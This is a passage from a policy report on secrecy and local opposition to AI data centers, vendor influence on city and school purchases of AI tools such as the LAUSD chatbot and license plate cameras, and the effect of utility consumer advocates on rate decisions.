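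Critics think the main purpose of the secrecy is to secure projects before anyone objects. One told Spotlight PA that by the time people find out, the project has so much momentum that "it's essentially too late to stop it". Jane Kirtley, a professor of media law quoted by News From The States, thinks small towns are especially vulnerable because few reporters or residents are watching and a council can keep a secret for a long time.

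Nobody seems to have measured whether the agreements change decisions. Virginia is a poor place to test this because only six localities there had no agreement, while 25 did. Microsoft's promise may allow a better test. A researcher could compare how often councils approved its projects before and after March 2026, and on what terms, then do the same for Google, Amazon and Meta. If Microsoft's approvals fell or its tax breaks shrank while the others' didn't, secrecy had probably been helping it. The comparison would need a few years of projects, and Microsoft may have changed its other dealings with towns at the same time.

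### Attempts to limit the secrecy

Legislators in at least ten states proposed limits on nondisclosure agreements in economic development deals in 2026. Some bills would ban the agreements in all such deals, some would ban them only for data centers, and others would restrict what they can hide. Few of these bills had become law when the sources tracking them were written. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* reports that bills in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois had not passed at the time of writing. That may have changed, since Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers* suggests that some states have begun to act.

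Some local governments have adopted their own limits on nondisclosure agreements. In Pima County, Arizona, the agreements now expire 90 days before any county body votes on a project, and the county must then publish all the details. Big Rapids Township, Michigan, forbids its officials and employees to sign them on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding.

Ninety days' notice is much better than the 14 days Massachusetts requires before a zoning hearing, because it gives opponents time to hire an engineer and read the water study. But a developer who dislikes the rule can take the project to the next county, and a town competing for investment may be reluctant to risk that. A state law would keep developers from avoiding the rule by moving elsewhere in the state.

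### Harwood approves a data center in a few weeks

Harwood, North Dakota, has about 940 people and is ten miles from Fargo. In July 2025 its mayor, Blake Hankey, and the mayor of Fargo signed nondisclosure agreements with the developer Applied Digital, which later required them in Louisiana too. In September the Harwood council rezoned 320 acres from agricultural to light industrial use, and construction began that month.

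Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, says residents learned of the project about three weeks before construction started. Rogelberg (2026, *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*) reports that Swartz was worried about noise at an elementary school within about a mile of the site, and claims that the council did not let him speak at a meeting. Applied Digital says it holds town halls and one-on-one meetings well beyond what the law requires. Both accounts could be true if most of those meetings took place after officials had made up their minds.

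Swartz and other residents formed a group called Voices of Harwood and drafted an amendment to the town's charter, which is harder for a council to change than an ordinary ordinance. For any large project, the amendment would have required an independent review of the technical claims, at least one public hearing, and written findings backed by substantial evidence. Voters rejected it 325 to 105 on November 3, 2026 (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

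If most people in Harwood had felt cheated by their officials, an amendment meant to prevent a repeat should have won more than 24 percent of the vote. But it also covered other large projects, and it would not have affected the data center already under construction. Hankey, who campaigned against the amendment, objected to reading the result as a simple verdict on data centers. Some voters may have liked the project by then, and others may have thought the new rules would deter ordinary businesses.

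### Festus votes out its council

In Festus, Missouri, south of St. Louis, the developer CRG Clayco wanted to build a $6 billion data center on 360 acres. City officials discussed it for months before its details became public. Greg Camp, the city administrator, called the tax revenue a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. The council unanimously approved the early steps, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Voters in a Missouri town ousted every incumbent council member* (2026).

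Opposition grew through the winter. On March 30, 2026, hundreds of people filled a high school gym to demand that the council reject the development agreement, and the council approved it by 6 to 2. Eight days later, four of the eight members stood for reelection and all four lost. Leader Publications' *Jefferson County voters pass property tax freeze; Arnold, Festus incumbents ousted* gives the results:

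| Ward | Incumbent | Vote on March 30 | Incumbent's share | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jim Collier | Yes | 34.6% | 64.2% |
| 2 | Brian Wehner | No | 20.2% | 70.0% |
| 3 | Bobby Venz | Yes | 17.6% | 49.9% |
| 4 | Jim Tinnin | Yes | 19.6% | 65.4% |

Wehner's defeat is the most revealing because it came despite a late vote against the agreement. Voters may have been punishing the earlier unanimous votes, or the secrecy. All four winners had campaigned for openness and against the data center. Opponents had obtained officials' text messages through a records request, and one message called them "a sideshow of uneducated people".

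Turnout rose from 920 voters the year before to 2,126. The election was still held off-cycle, in April, and the neighbors were the motivated minority that benefited from the timing. Collier lost by 96 votes, a margin that a developer with a few dozen loyal households in the ward could not have overcome.

The election did not stop the project. A development agreement is a contract, so a new council that canceled it would risk a lawsuit from the developer. KCUR's *Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news* (2026) reported in late April that the project was going ahead and that the main obstacle was a lawsuit by a residents' group, Wake Up JeffCo. The group alleges that the old council broke the state's open meetings law and wants a court to reverse its decisions.

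Opponents also collected signatures to recall the mayor and the three remaining councilmen who had voted yes. In June the council refused, by votes of 4 to 3, to call the elections (Carbery, *Festus City Council derails recalls*). A judge dismissed a lawsuit over the recalls on August 31. CRG had not applied for any permits by mid-June, and at the end of the month it presented a revised design to the council in closed session (Carbery, *City, CRG meet in closed session; updated Festus data center design discussed*). A hearing that could decide the Wake Up JeffCo case without a trial is set for December 10, 2026.

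Some officials elsewhere may see the Festus results and refuse a project to save their seats. St. Charles, also near St. Louis, had already passed a yearlong moratorium after residents opposed an earlier proposal from the same developer. In Pennsylvania, county officials have repeatedly voted against rezoning land in Anthony Township for a data center that the power company Talen wants.

### The ballot measures of November 3, 2026

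Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers that day, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that a yes vote would have limited data centers in 28 of the measures and helped data centers in the other 13, so CNBC was not quite right to describe them all as restrictions.

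Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, breaks down the 41 results for Ballotpedia:

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Passed |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large data centers | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Passed |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Passed |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Passed |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Passed |
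| Advisory votes against data centers | 2 | Passed |
| Advisory votes for data centers | 7 | Failed |
| Rezonings for a project in Wilmington, Ohio | 4 | Failed |
| Other measures that would have helped a project | 2 | Failed |
| Harwood's review requirements | 1 | Failed |

Data centers lost 40 of the 41 measures, and Harwood was the exception. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 45 measures, with the same single exception. Its count may be higher because it used county election offices and local reporting as well as Ballotpedia's list. Data centers also lost all six measures that voters had decided earlier in the year.

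Voters chose limits whether that required a yes or a no vote, so a habit of voting no to anything unfamiliar can't explain the results. Low turnout can't explain them either, because the measures were on the midterm election ballot. However, nine of the 40 defeats were advisory and have no legal force.

The places that voted were not a random sample of American towns, because towns that welcomed a data center, or never noticed one, had no reason to hold a vote. Of the 38 measures that Ballotpedia had counted by September, residents had put 31 on the ballot by petition, which is hard to do where few people object. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

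Most of the measures set rules for future projects, but a referendum on a rezoning can overturn a council's approval. In Wilmington, the council rezoned four parcels for a proposed $6 billion data center. Opponents filed 1,529 signatures, more than the 1,122 they needed for a referendum, and voters rejected all four rezonings.

Many petitions never get that far. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents of a rezoning collected about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. Petition rules may therefore decide as many cases as local opinion does.

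### Accountability or capture by neighbors

A crowd that persuades a council to turn down a data center may represent the town or only the nearest street. The Boston research on housing is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. The comparison is weaker for data centers, though, because an apartment block has future tenants who would benefit from it but can't vote in the town yet, and a data center has no residents.

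Opinion polls also suggest that opposition extends well beyond the people who attend hearings. About 71 percent of American adults oppose building data centers in their area, and barely a quarter favor it, according to a Gallup survey reported in McDowell News' *Data center politics*. People asked about their own area may answer as neighbors, so this result doesn't show whether they oppose data centers elsewhere. A Bowling Green State University poll in October is more telling because its question covered all of Ohio. It found that 71 percent favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

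Public opinion could still be a poor guide to the public interest. In the earlier example, a project lowers the value of 500 homes by $20,000 each, a loss of $10 million. With the abatement described above, it would bring the town $25 million in taxes over ten years, so the town could repay the homeowners in full and keep $15 million. If the council refuses the project without considering such a deal, the other residents lose out. But if voters across the town know these figures and still say no, they may value quiet or farmland more than $15 million, and that is their decision to make.

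For zoning boards, Carpenter and Moss's test can use the land-use plan as its standard. A board that refuses to rezone farmland that its plan reserves for farming is applying the standard, even if neighbors objected loudly. If it repeatedly refused data centers on land the plan set aside for heavy industry, against its staff's advice, pressure from neighbors would be a more likely explanation. If it repeatedly approved rezonings against the plan and its staff's advice, after months of private talks with developers, that would be good evidence that developers had captured it. The plan is only a starting point, since homeowners and landowners both try to influence what goes into it.

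The precinct returns from November 3 could show how far opposition spreads. A researcher could measure the distance from each Ohio precinct to the nearest proposed site and compare it with the vote. If support for limits fell from 80 percent next to the site to 45 percent across town, the result would depend mainly on the neighbors, and a council that obeyed them would be ignoring most of its residents. If support stayed near 65 percent everywhere, the council would be right to listen. In Festus, candidates opposed to the data center won in all four wards, including those farther from the site, which is a small early hint that opposition extends beyond the neighbors.

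## Do vendors capture the public buying of AI systems

A school district buying a chatbot attracts far less public attention than a zoning fight. Vendors have a lot of influence over such purchases, mainly because they know more than the buyer, their products are hard to replace, and many small purchases skip review. Studies from Lithuania, the Czech Republic and Brazil suggest that political donations can win public contracts, but none covers AI systems. Purchasing law is meant to secure open competition and value for money, but buyers often don't publish the records that would show whether they got either.

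### The steps of a purchase

The best account of how American cities buy AI comes from Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, who interviewed 19 employees of seven cities. These cities buy AI through the same process as pencils and school buses. A full competitive purchase goes roughly like this:

1. A department decides that it needs something, such as software to answer residents' questions.
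2. Staff write a specification and publish a request for proposals.
3. Vendors submit proposals.
4. A committee scores them and asks the leading vendors for a demonstration.
5. The city negotiates a contract with the winner. Some cities require a council vote on every contract, while others let staff sign without one.
6. When the contract ends, the city renews it or asks for bids again.

In one city, each evaluator scored every proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, and the group then met to pick three finalists. The choice of criteria can matter more than the scoring. Suppose one of four criteria is "works with our existing records system". The company that sold the city that system gets 15 and its rival gets 6, so the rival has to average three points more on the other three criteria to tie. If the company suggested that criterion, it shaped the result before anyone bid. But software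 that can't read the city's records is useless, so honest staff might have written the same criterion.

A city can avoid running its own competition by "piggybacking" on a contract that another government has negotiated. This saves months, but the city often has to accept the other government's terms.

### Purchases that skip the review

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI tools without a formal competition. Their nineteen interviews, mostly in larger cities, can't establish the proportion, but they do show how cities acquire the tools.

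Many cities let employees buy items below a certain price with a government purchasing card. One procurement director said the price limit was meant to sort purchases by risk. Price is a poor guide to the risks of AI. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and in another an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker. With a $5,000 limit, a department could spend $4,800 to give 20 people a $20-a-month chatbot for a year, and the city's technology staff might never hear of it.

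Free pilots and donations can also avoid review because they cost nothing. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". When a grant pays for a system, the city may still hold a competition, but its council has less reason to ask whether the product is worth the money until the grant runs out.

Public bodies buy other AI tools as part of larger contracts. In 2023 San Diego's school district bought a tool that suggests grades for students' writing, in a contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin. The school board approved the contract unanimously and without discussion, alongside more than 70 other items, according to The Markup's *California's Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals* (2024). Two board members later said they hadn't known the district had signed a contract involving AI. A teacher who liked the tool said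 it sometimes gave students the wrong grade. With so many items on the agenda, the contract could pass without scrutiny, and nothing suggests that Houghton Mifflin hid the tool or pressured anyone.

Vendors also add AI to software after the sale. Employees in several cities told Johnson and colleagues that they struggled to turn off new AI features in programs they couldn't do without. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with Zoom's AI notetaker.

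Bundling has a similar effect on larger contracts. Sacramento's $17.7 million renewal with Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, also includes AI video tools and drone detection (Wu, 2026, *Sacramento's $17.7M Axon contract buys body cameras, AI video tools*). A council member who doubts one of these products may have to vote against the body cameras to reject it.

### Why buyers depend on vendors

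Much of what city employees know about AI products comes from sales demonstrations. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might make things up, because the vendor never raised the subject. When employees did ask questions, vendors often refused to answer, citing intellectual property. They refused to say how accurate a system was for different groups of people, or whether they would train their models on the city's data.

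The answers cities do get from vendors are hard to use. If one vendor reports 95 percent accuracy on its own test data and another reports 90 percent on a different set, the second product may still be better. One city had to create its own measures of whether its gunshot detection system worked because the vendor offered neither results nor guidance.

Sequeira (2026), in *Schools spend big on AI, but struggle to know what's worth buying*, found some school officials overwhelmed by the number of products on offer. British councils instead have too few suppliers for their specialized needs. *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of British public bodies, quotes a participant who said councils were "at the mercy of vendors to an extent".

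Once a system is in place, replacing it costs money. If a city would have to spend $300,000 to move its data and retrain staff, and contracts last three years, the current vendor can charge up to $100,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save money. A vendor that expects this can afford to offer a low first-year price. The records of the City of Everett, Washington, include an order form from Flock Safety, best known for AI-powered cameras that read license plates. The form lists charges of $50,000 at signing and $450,000 a year after the first year, and the customer generally can't cancel once an opt-out period ends.

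The difficulty of switching vendors can also decide a vote. New York City's school board failed to approve a $1.65 million contract with the software company Oracle in August 2026. It passed the contract weeks later, after officials warned of disruption, though some members voted for it reluctantly (Zimmerman (2026), in *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval*). The contract was for ordinary software, but the same could easily happen with an AI system that a district uses every day.

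Lock-in pushes decisions towards a vendor even when officials feel no loyalty to it and it has not corrupted or persuaded anyone. This makes capture hard to identify.

Hiring former officials is a more direct way for vendors to influence public buying, but the evidence on it comes from outside AI. *How firms, bureaucrats, and ministries benefit from the revolving door* (2025) examines Japanese nonprofits that hire retired civil servants. One center hired 21 officials from the ministry responsible for land and transport, which then supplied about 93 percent of the value of the center's government contracts. This alone doesn't show that the hires brought in the contracts, since officials may retire to organizations their ministry already pays.

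### A chatbot for Los Angeles schools

In June 2023 the Los Angeles school board approved a $6.2 million contract with AllHere, a small Boston company, for a student chatbot called Ed. The district launched it in March 2024 and shelved it about three months later, after AllHere had laid off more than half its staff. By then the district had paid about $3 million.

*AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026) describes a calendar invitation for a meeting at district headquarters on January 18, 2023, five months before the vote on the contract. Debra Kerr, a consultant for AllHere and a close friend of the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, sent the invitation. AllHere's founder and several senior district staff were invited, though Keierleber and Moore could not confirm that the meeting took place. Kerr later claimed a $630,000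 commission from AllHere, about a tenth of the contract's value. AllHere disputed the claim.

AllHere went bankrupt in 2024, and prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors. She pleaded not guilty. In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office and a house near Miami that reportedly belongs to Kerr (Fortune, 2026). The warrants were sealed, so any connection to AllHere was unconfirmed, and in March Keierleber and Moore wrote that nobody had accused Carvalho of wrongdoing. He denies any wrongdoing and says that AllHere won through legally required bidding and that he had no role in choosing it. He resigned on June 21, citing the need to avoid distractions (Education Week, 2026). The board had planned to vote on firing him for cause, according to *Newly-released letters show LAUSD moved to fire Carvalho before he resigned* (Dale and Yu, 2026).

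Vendors often meet buyers before a competition, which is a good way for a district to learn what is on sale. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this access would matter only if it changed the outcome. The specification and the evaluators' scores would help to show whether it did. If the specification asked for features that only AllHere had pitched, that would be strong evidence of vendor influence. If evaluators who had never met Kerr gave AllHere the top score on criteria that suited several companies, the meeting probably mattered little.

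The public still couldn't see these documents in March 2026. The 74, the education news site that Keierleber and Moore write for, had requested the bids and evaluations in September 2024. Seventeen months later, a district paralegal asked whether it still wanted them. Carvalho had promised that a task force would study the failure in about three months, but after 19 months it had published nothing.

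The contract did contain protections. When a former AllHere manager alleged that the company had mishandled students' data, Carvalho told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that such conduct would violate the contract. These terms help only if someone at the district checks whether the vendor is keeping them.

### License plate cameras in Denver

Denver installed 111 Flock cameras at 70 intersections in 2024 as an eight-month pilot. The cameras photograph every passing car and alert the police within about 15 seconds when a plate matches a stolen vehicle or one linked to a crime. Mayor Mike Johnston then proposed a two-year extension. Residents objected, partly because they feared that immigration agents would use the data, and the mayor's office eventually asked the council to reject the extension. The council did so on May 5, 2025, by 12 votes to 0 (Axios, *Denver's controversial license plate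 reader extension rejected*, 2025).

The cameras stayed up under a new contract that the mayor's office signed that summer for just under $500,000, the amount at which the council has to approve. When it ran out in October, Flock agreed to continue for five more months at no charge, again without a council vote. Government Technology's *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers* describes the extension's new terms, including that Flock would pay $100,000 each time it shared Denver's data with a federal agency. Residents packed a town hall that week to protest, according to Axios' *Public outrage grows against Johnston over Flock contract renewal* (2025).

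On March 31, 2026, the council finally approved a contract with a different vendor, voting 7 to 6 for a one-year, $150,000 deal with Axon for 50 cameras. The city removed Flock's cameras the same day. According to The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union said the council had received the contract only five days before the committee vote.

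Flock's free extension is the clearest case here of a vendor helping an official avoid a vote. But Johnston already wanted the cameras, and his office credited them with 352 arrests and 250 recovered vehicles. Those figures don't account for arrests the police would have made anyway, though a mayor could believe them without Flock's help. The council's threshold for requiring a vote failed because it applied to each contract separately. If it had counted everything the city had paid or promised Flock since the pilot, the summer contract would very likely have needed a vote.

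Opponents did change the outcome. Denver ended up with fewer than half as many cameras, a shorter commitment and, according to the city, no federal access to the data.

### Opponents rarely organize outside policing

Flock's cameras have drawn opposition in many other places. The city council in Columbia, Missouri, voted 5–2 in November 2026 not to renew its Flock contract, after dozens of residents spoke against it (Matos (2026), in *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*). A San Diego council committee voted unanimously in October to advance a proposal to cancel the city's contract (McWhinney (2026), in *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*). Oklahoma City renewed its contract despite widespread opposition, but Smothers (2026) reports that the council imposed oversight on the company for the first time (*City Council votes to renew contract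 for controversial Flock cameras*).

The Los Angeles City Council voted 9–6 in October to veto a police pilot of Axon's license plate readers, but the veto failed because it needed ten votes (Rainey 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*).

People object to these cameras because they drive past them, but few parents see the contract for an AI tutor. The Los Angeles school district's $6.2 million chatbot cost about $16 per current student, so families had little reason to read the bids. Most AI purchases therefore resemble what Wilson called client politics, where one firm gains a lot and many people each lose a little. No consumer advocate argues the other side, as one would in a utility rate case, and the decision makers are mostly career staff who don't stand for election.

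A vendor's rivals are often its only organized opponents. They can keep an incumbent's prices down, but they have no reason to argue that the city doesn't need the product. Axon gained from the campaign against Flock in Denver and again in Reno, where the council voted 5–2 to replace Flock's cameras under an eight-year, $21.8 million Axon agreement (Heath 2026, *Flock is out in Reno*). Opponents in Reno got a new vendor, and its contract will still be running after many of the council members who approved it have left office.

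The small size of most contracts also limits what a vendor would spend to win one. A developer might finance a county election to get a billion-dollar data center, but doing so for a $150,000 camera contract would make no sense. Vendors have more to gain from influencing a document that many buyers copy. If one government negotiates a cooperative contract and 500 cities adopt it at $40,000 each, the contract is worth $20 million.

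A large buyer can stand up to vendors. In October 2026 New York City barred 38 AI products from its schools, including a chatbot that its own Education Department had developed. Some vendors said their products didn't belong on the list, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). Few vendors would want to lose the country's largest school district, but a rural district that refused a product would barely affect its maker's sales.

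### Do gifts and personal ties win contracts

The best evidence on political donations and public contracts comes from Lithuania, which banned company donations to parties from January 1, 2012. *Political Contributions and Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, 2017) compares donors with other bidders before and after the ban, using 250,000 contracts and 600,000 bids from 2008 to 2013.

Before the ban, donors won more often than non-donors, and the two groups' chances of winning moved in parallel. After the ban, donors' chances fell by five percentage points relative to non-donors', and the gap disappeared.

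Officials could have favored donors by writing specifications that only a donor could meet, or by leaking rivals' sealed bids. Baltrunaite found little sign of the first, since the ban barely changed how often a donor was the only bidder or how complex the tender descriptions were. After the ban, donors won less often in tenders with several bidders, and before it they had more often won by narrow margins, as one would expect if they knew their rivals' bids. Suppose a company could do a job for $80,000 and would normally bid $88,000. If it learns that its only rival has bid $100,000, it can bid $99,000 and still win, and the public pays $11,000 more.

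After the ban, former donors cut their prices by an estimated 24 percent. They won 29 percent of contracts, and public purchases were about 14 percent of the economy, so the favoritism had cost roughly

0.14 × 0.29 × 0.24 ≈ 0.0097

or almost 1 percent of GDP a year. This assumes that the ban caused the whole price cut and that quality didn't fall.

Studies of Brazil compare companies whose candidate barely won with companies whose candidate barely lost. Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson found in *The Spoils of Victory* that public works companies gained contracts worth at least 14 times their gift when they had backed a winning congressional candidate from the ruling party. The study found no effect for candidates of allied parties. At a 10 percent profit margin, contracts worth 14 times the gift would yield $1.40 in profit for every dollar given, which is a good return but much more believable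 than the returns Van Orden calculated for utilities.

Vendors may gain influence in ways other than gifts. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) looked at close mayoral races in Brazil and found that companies also won more contracts if they had supplied the winner's campaign or if their owners belonged to a party in the winner's coalition.

The Czech evidence is the most useful for AI because it separates strict purchasing procedures from loose ones. Titl and Geys, in *Political donations and the allocation of public procurement contracts*, found that when a company gave 10 percent more to a party that then gained power, the value of its contracts rose by 0.5 to 0.6 percent. The effect appeared only in contracts awarded under less restrictive procedures. Many AI purchases go through such procedures because they are small or have only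 one plausible vendor.

Some AI purchases are so small that politics probably doesn't affect them. An employee who buys a chatbot subscription with a purchasing card is unlikely to know who donated to the mayor. Political gifts should matter most for contracts large enough for a mayor to care about but small enough to avoid a full competition, such as Denver's summer contract with Flock. Unlike buyers in Lithuania, American cities usually score quality as well as price, which gives officials more room to favor a friend and makes favoritism harder to detect.

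A researcher could test for capture directly by matching AI vendors' donations to city candidates with the contracts those cities signed, then comparing vendors whose candidates narrowly won with those whose candidates narrowly lost. Camera contracts would be the easiest to start with, since councils usually vote on them in public.

### Rules written for buyers

The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors to complete an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a system's training data and how the vendor tested it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 vendors and officials and analyzed 39 completed FactSheets. Officials wanted to use the answers to assess risk, but vendors often treated the form as marketing or a harmless chore. The answers often lacked the detail an official would need, and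 the coalition mostly checked whether vendors had filled in every box, not whether the answers were true.

The vendors in the study had volunteered to disclose, so the average vendor probably discloses less. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the form is useful for starting a conversation, provided tests or outside evaluators check the claims. A public inventory of a city's AI systems would have a similar limit. Residents could learn from it that a system exists, but it would soon be out of date if nobody recorded the features vendors add later.

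Publishing contracts and bids would cost little, since the buyer already has them. If the Los Angeles school district had released the bids and scores for the AllHere contract on the day of the vote, reporters could have examined the choice before the district paid the company. Losing bidders would also have had a strong incentive to read them.

Three of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had added a separate AI review, which can cover free and cheap tools as well as formal purchases. The review worked best where it could block a purchase. In one of these cities, a vendor called basic performance figures "proprietary", and the official in charge refused to buy. Where reviewers could only advise, cities often went ahead with purchases even when the vendor did not meet their standards.

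Stricter limits on sole-source purchases and small contracts should also help, but perhaps least where favoritism is worst. *Growth by Intervention* (2026), a paper on Hungary's construction industry, describes a 2025 Czech study by Celis Galvez and colleagues, which found that tighter purchasing rules lowered final contract prices in general, but not for contracts won by politically connected companies. Requiring competition may change little if officials can leak bids or tailor specifications to a favored company.

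Competition can still improve the terms when officials want it to. The City of Boulder, Colorado, opened its license plate cameras to competing bids and made its data-sharing principles a condition of bidding. It kept its 30 Flock cameras running during the search, so the incumbent vendor stayed in place while the city looked for alternatives.

Some cities require their council to approve surveillance technology, or at least receive regular reports on it. Anchorage, Alaska, adopted reporting and oversight rules for police drones, AI programs and other tools in November 2026, according to *Anchorage Police Surveillance Tools Get New Oversight Under City Ordinance* (2026). Johnson and colleagues found that cities with surveillance or privacy rules asked vendors harder questions, but these cities may have adopted the rules because they already cared about privacy. We lack good evaluations of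 whether such ordinances change what cities buy. The cases of Denver and Los Angeles suggest that it matters whether the council must approve pilots and extensions of any value, and how many votes it needs to stop one.

### The case for close contact

Vendors and many buyers would argue that a city learns what it needs through close contact with vendors. One vendor told a city about the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city then wrote rules to keep them out of places where they were inaccurate. A city that met vendors only through sealed proposals might have learned of these limits only after an accident.

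Speed is also a fair argument for skipping a full competition, because AI products change so quickly that a specification can be out of date by the time bids arrive. A competition that takes $30,000 of staff time makes no sense for a $10,000 tool. A short, cheap pilot also lets staff test a product instead of trusting the demonstration. Cities in the interview study usually had to sign a contract before they could use a system, and some regretted the terms once problems appeared.

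A ban on free pilots and early meetings would remove some of the best ways to catch a bad product, so it would be better to keep them and limit what they lead to. A pilot could end automatically unless the council votes to continue it after staff publish their own test results. Under that rule, Denver's pilot would have ended with the 12–0 vote, and the mayor would have needed to persuade the council to keep the cameras. A city that meets one vendor before a competition could offer that vendor's rivals the same meeting.

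## Which safeguards have resisted industry influence

Utility regulation has safeguards that public purchasing mostly lacks, and researchers have tested some of the older ones. The best tested is the consumer advocate, which argues for household customers in rate cases. Advocates seem to reduce utilities' profits modestly. There is less evidence for the other safeguards, and one of them, a waiting period before regulators can take industry jobs, may do some harm.

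Legislators wrote most of these rules with regulated companies in mind, and an AI firm that buys electricity is only a customer. A ban on gifts from regulated companies, for example, doesn't stop a data center owner from giving them.

### Consumer advocates

Most advocates' offices date from the 1970s and early 1980s, when rising fuel costs pushed up bills and many people suspected that utilities had captured the commissions. More than 40 states now have one, according to *Public Advocate* (2025), a guide from the energy research group RMI. In 2009 a typical office had 10 to 15 staff and $1 million to $2 million a year to cover every utility in its state.

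A consumer advocate has no vote on rates, but it can see the evidence a utility files, call its own witnesses and appeal to the courts. The witnesses matter because a court may overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the evidence. In a 2006 Illinois case, the utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return on equity of 11 percent. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents the state's utility customers, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission's staff recommended 10.19 percent, and the commission allowed 10.045 percent.

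Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, looked for a wider pattern in 1,349 major rate reviews of American electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. In simplified form, their model was:

allowed return on equity = b × advocate + interest rates, fuel costs and politics + state effect

Here b is the difference an office makes, and the state effect means the comparison is between each state's own decisions before and after it created an office.

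A plain average of allowed returns would still mislead, because utilities choose when to ask for more money. Suppose a commission would allow a return of 11 percent in a good year and 10 percent in a bad one, and an advocate lowers each by half a point. A utility that faces no advocate files in both years and averages 10.5 percent. A utility that faces one files only in the good year and also gets 10.5 percent, so comparing averages hides the advocate's effect. Fremeth and colleagues therefore estimated how likely a review was in each year, partly from changes in interest rates and fuel costs, and used those estimates to adjust the returns.

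Before the adjustment, returns were 0.33 percentage points lower with an advocate. After it, they were about 0.45 points lower. The average utility had $1.75 billion of equity, so this comes to

0.0045 × $1.75 billion ≈ $7.9 million a year

or 3.7 percent of its operating income. The saving from one average utility would pay for the whole office about four times over, even at the top of the budget range. It comes to only $6.12 a year per household, which is why households would not organize to win it themselves.

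The estimate depends on fewer states than the number of reviews suggests. Sixteen states created their office before 1980, so the data include no decisions from before those offices existed. Of the 17 that created one later, 13 had done so by 1984. For those 13, the comparison depends on a few years when interest rates were near record highs.

A state's politics could also explain part of the result, if the voters who wanted an advocate also wanted tougher commissioners. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) examines why 31 states created advocates between 1970 and 1995. Rising fuel costs made it more likely, but politics mattered more. Democratic governments were more likely to create an office when they doubted they would stay in power. One measure of their security was calculated by multiplying the share of recent years in which the governor's party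 had held the office by the average share of legislative seats held by the majority party. A party that had held the governorship for half the period, with 60 percent of the seats, would score 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 out of a maximum of 1.

Holburn and Vanden Bergh conclude that governments that feared losing power created consumer advocates to lock in a policy their successors might reverse. A government confident of reelection could monitor the commission directly. The pattern was strongest for advocates who represent only households, the group least able to organize.

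To deal with this problem, Fremeth and colleagues used the presence of a state ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about government. States with an ombudsman were more likely to have a consumer advocate, and ombudsmen don't take part in rate cases. This method gave a larger effect, 0.83 percentage points. But states that have an ombudsman may also choose stricter commissioners, so the larger figure may not be more accurate. An earlier study of the 1980s, which Holburn and Vanden Bergh cite, found a reduction of 0.19 to 0.37 points. A reduction of 0.2 to 0.5 points seems most believable.

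Lower returns count as resistance to industry influence only if returns were already too high. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that allowed returns exceed what shareholders require by 1 to 5 percentage points, which suggests that returns usually were too high and that advocates remove only part of the excess.

### Fewer rate cases and cheaper power for households

Utilities in states with an advocate were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review in a given year, a large difference given that the average chance was about 28 percent. Fewer reviews usually help customers when costs are rising, because utilities put off asking for higher rates. When interest rates are falling, though, a utility that avoids a review can keep an old, generous return.

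The finding most relevant to data centers is about how commissions divide costs between households and other customers. In the average utility's territory, households paid 38 percent more per kilowatt-hour than other customers. With an advocate, the gap was about 26 percent, which would save a household about $42 a year. RMI cites this figure as an indication of what an advocate can save. But the price data began in 1990, and only California, Tennessee and Wyoming created an advocate after that. California also restructured its electricity market and went through a power crisis in those years. The $42 estimate is therefore much less certain than the effect on profits, as Fremeth and colleagues acknowledge.

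A utility consumer advocate can argue that data centers should pay more without having power over the companies that own them, because the argument is about the utility's rates. Advocacy is therefore one of the few safeguards that affects an AI firm without a change in the law. But households may not always want the same thing. Katz and Schneider (2020), who had both worked as advocates, interviewed ten current and former advocates for *The Increasingly Complex Role of the Utility Consumer Advocate*. They describe disputes between households that want support for rooftop solar panels and households that can't afford the panels. Data centers could cause similar disputes between residents near a site and customers elsewhere who might get lower bills.

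### How advocates lose ground

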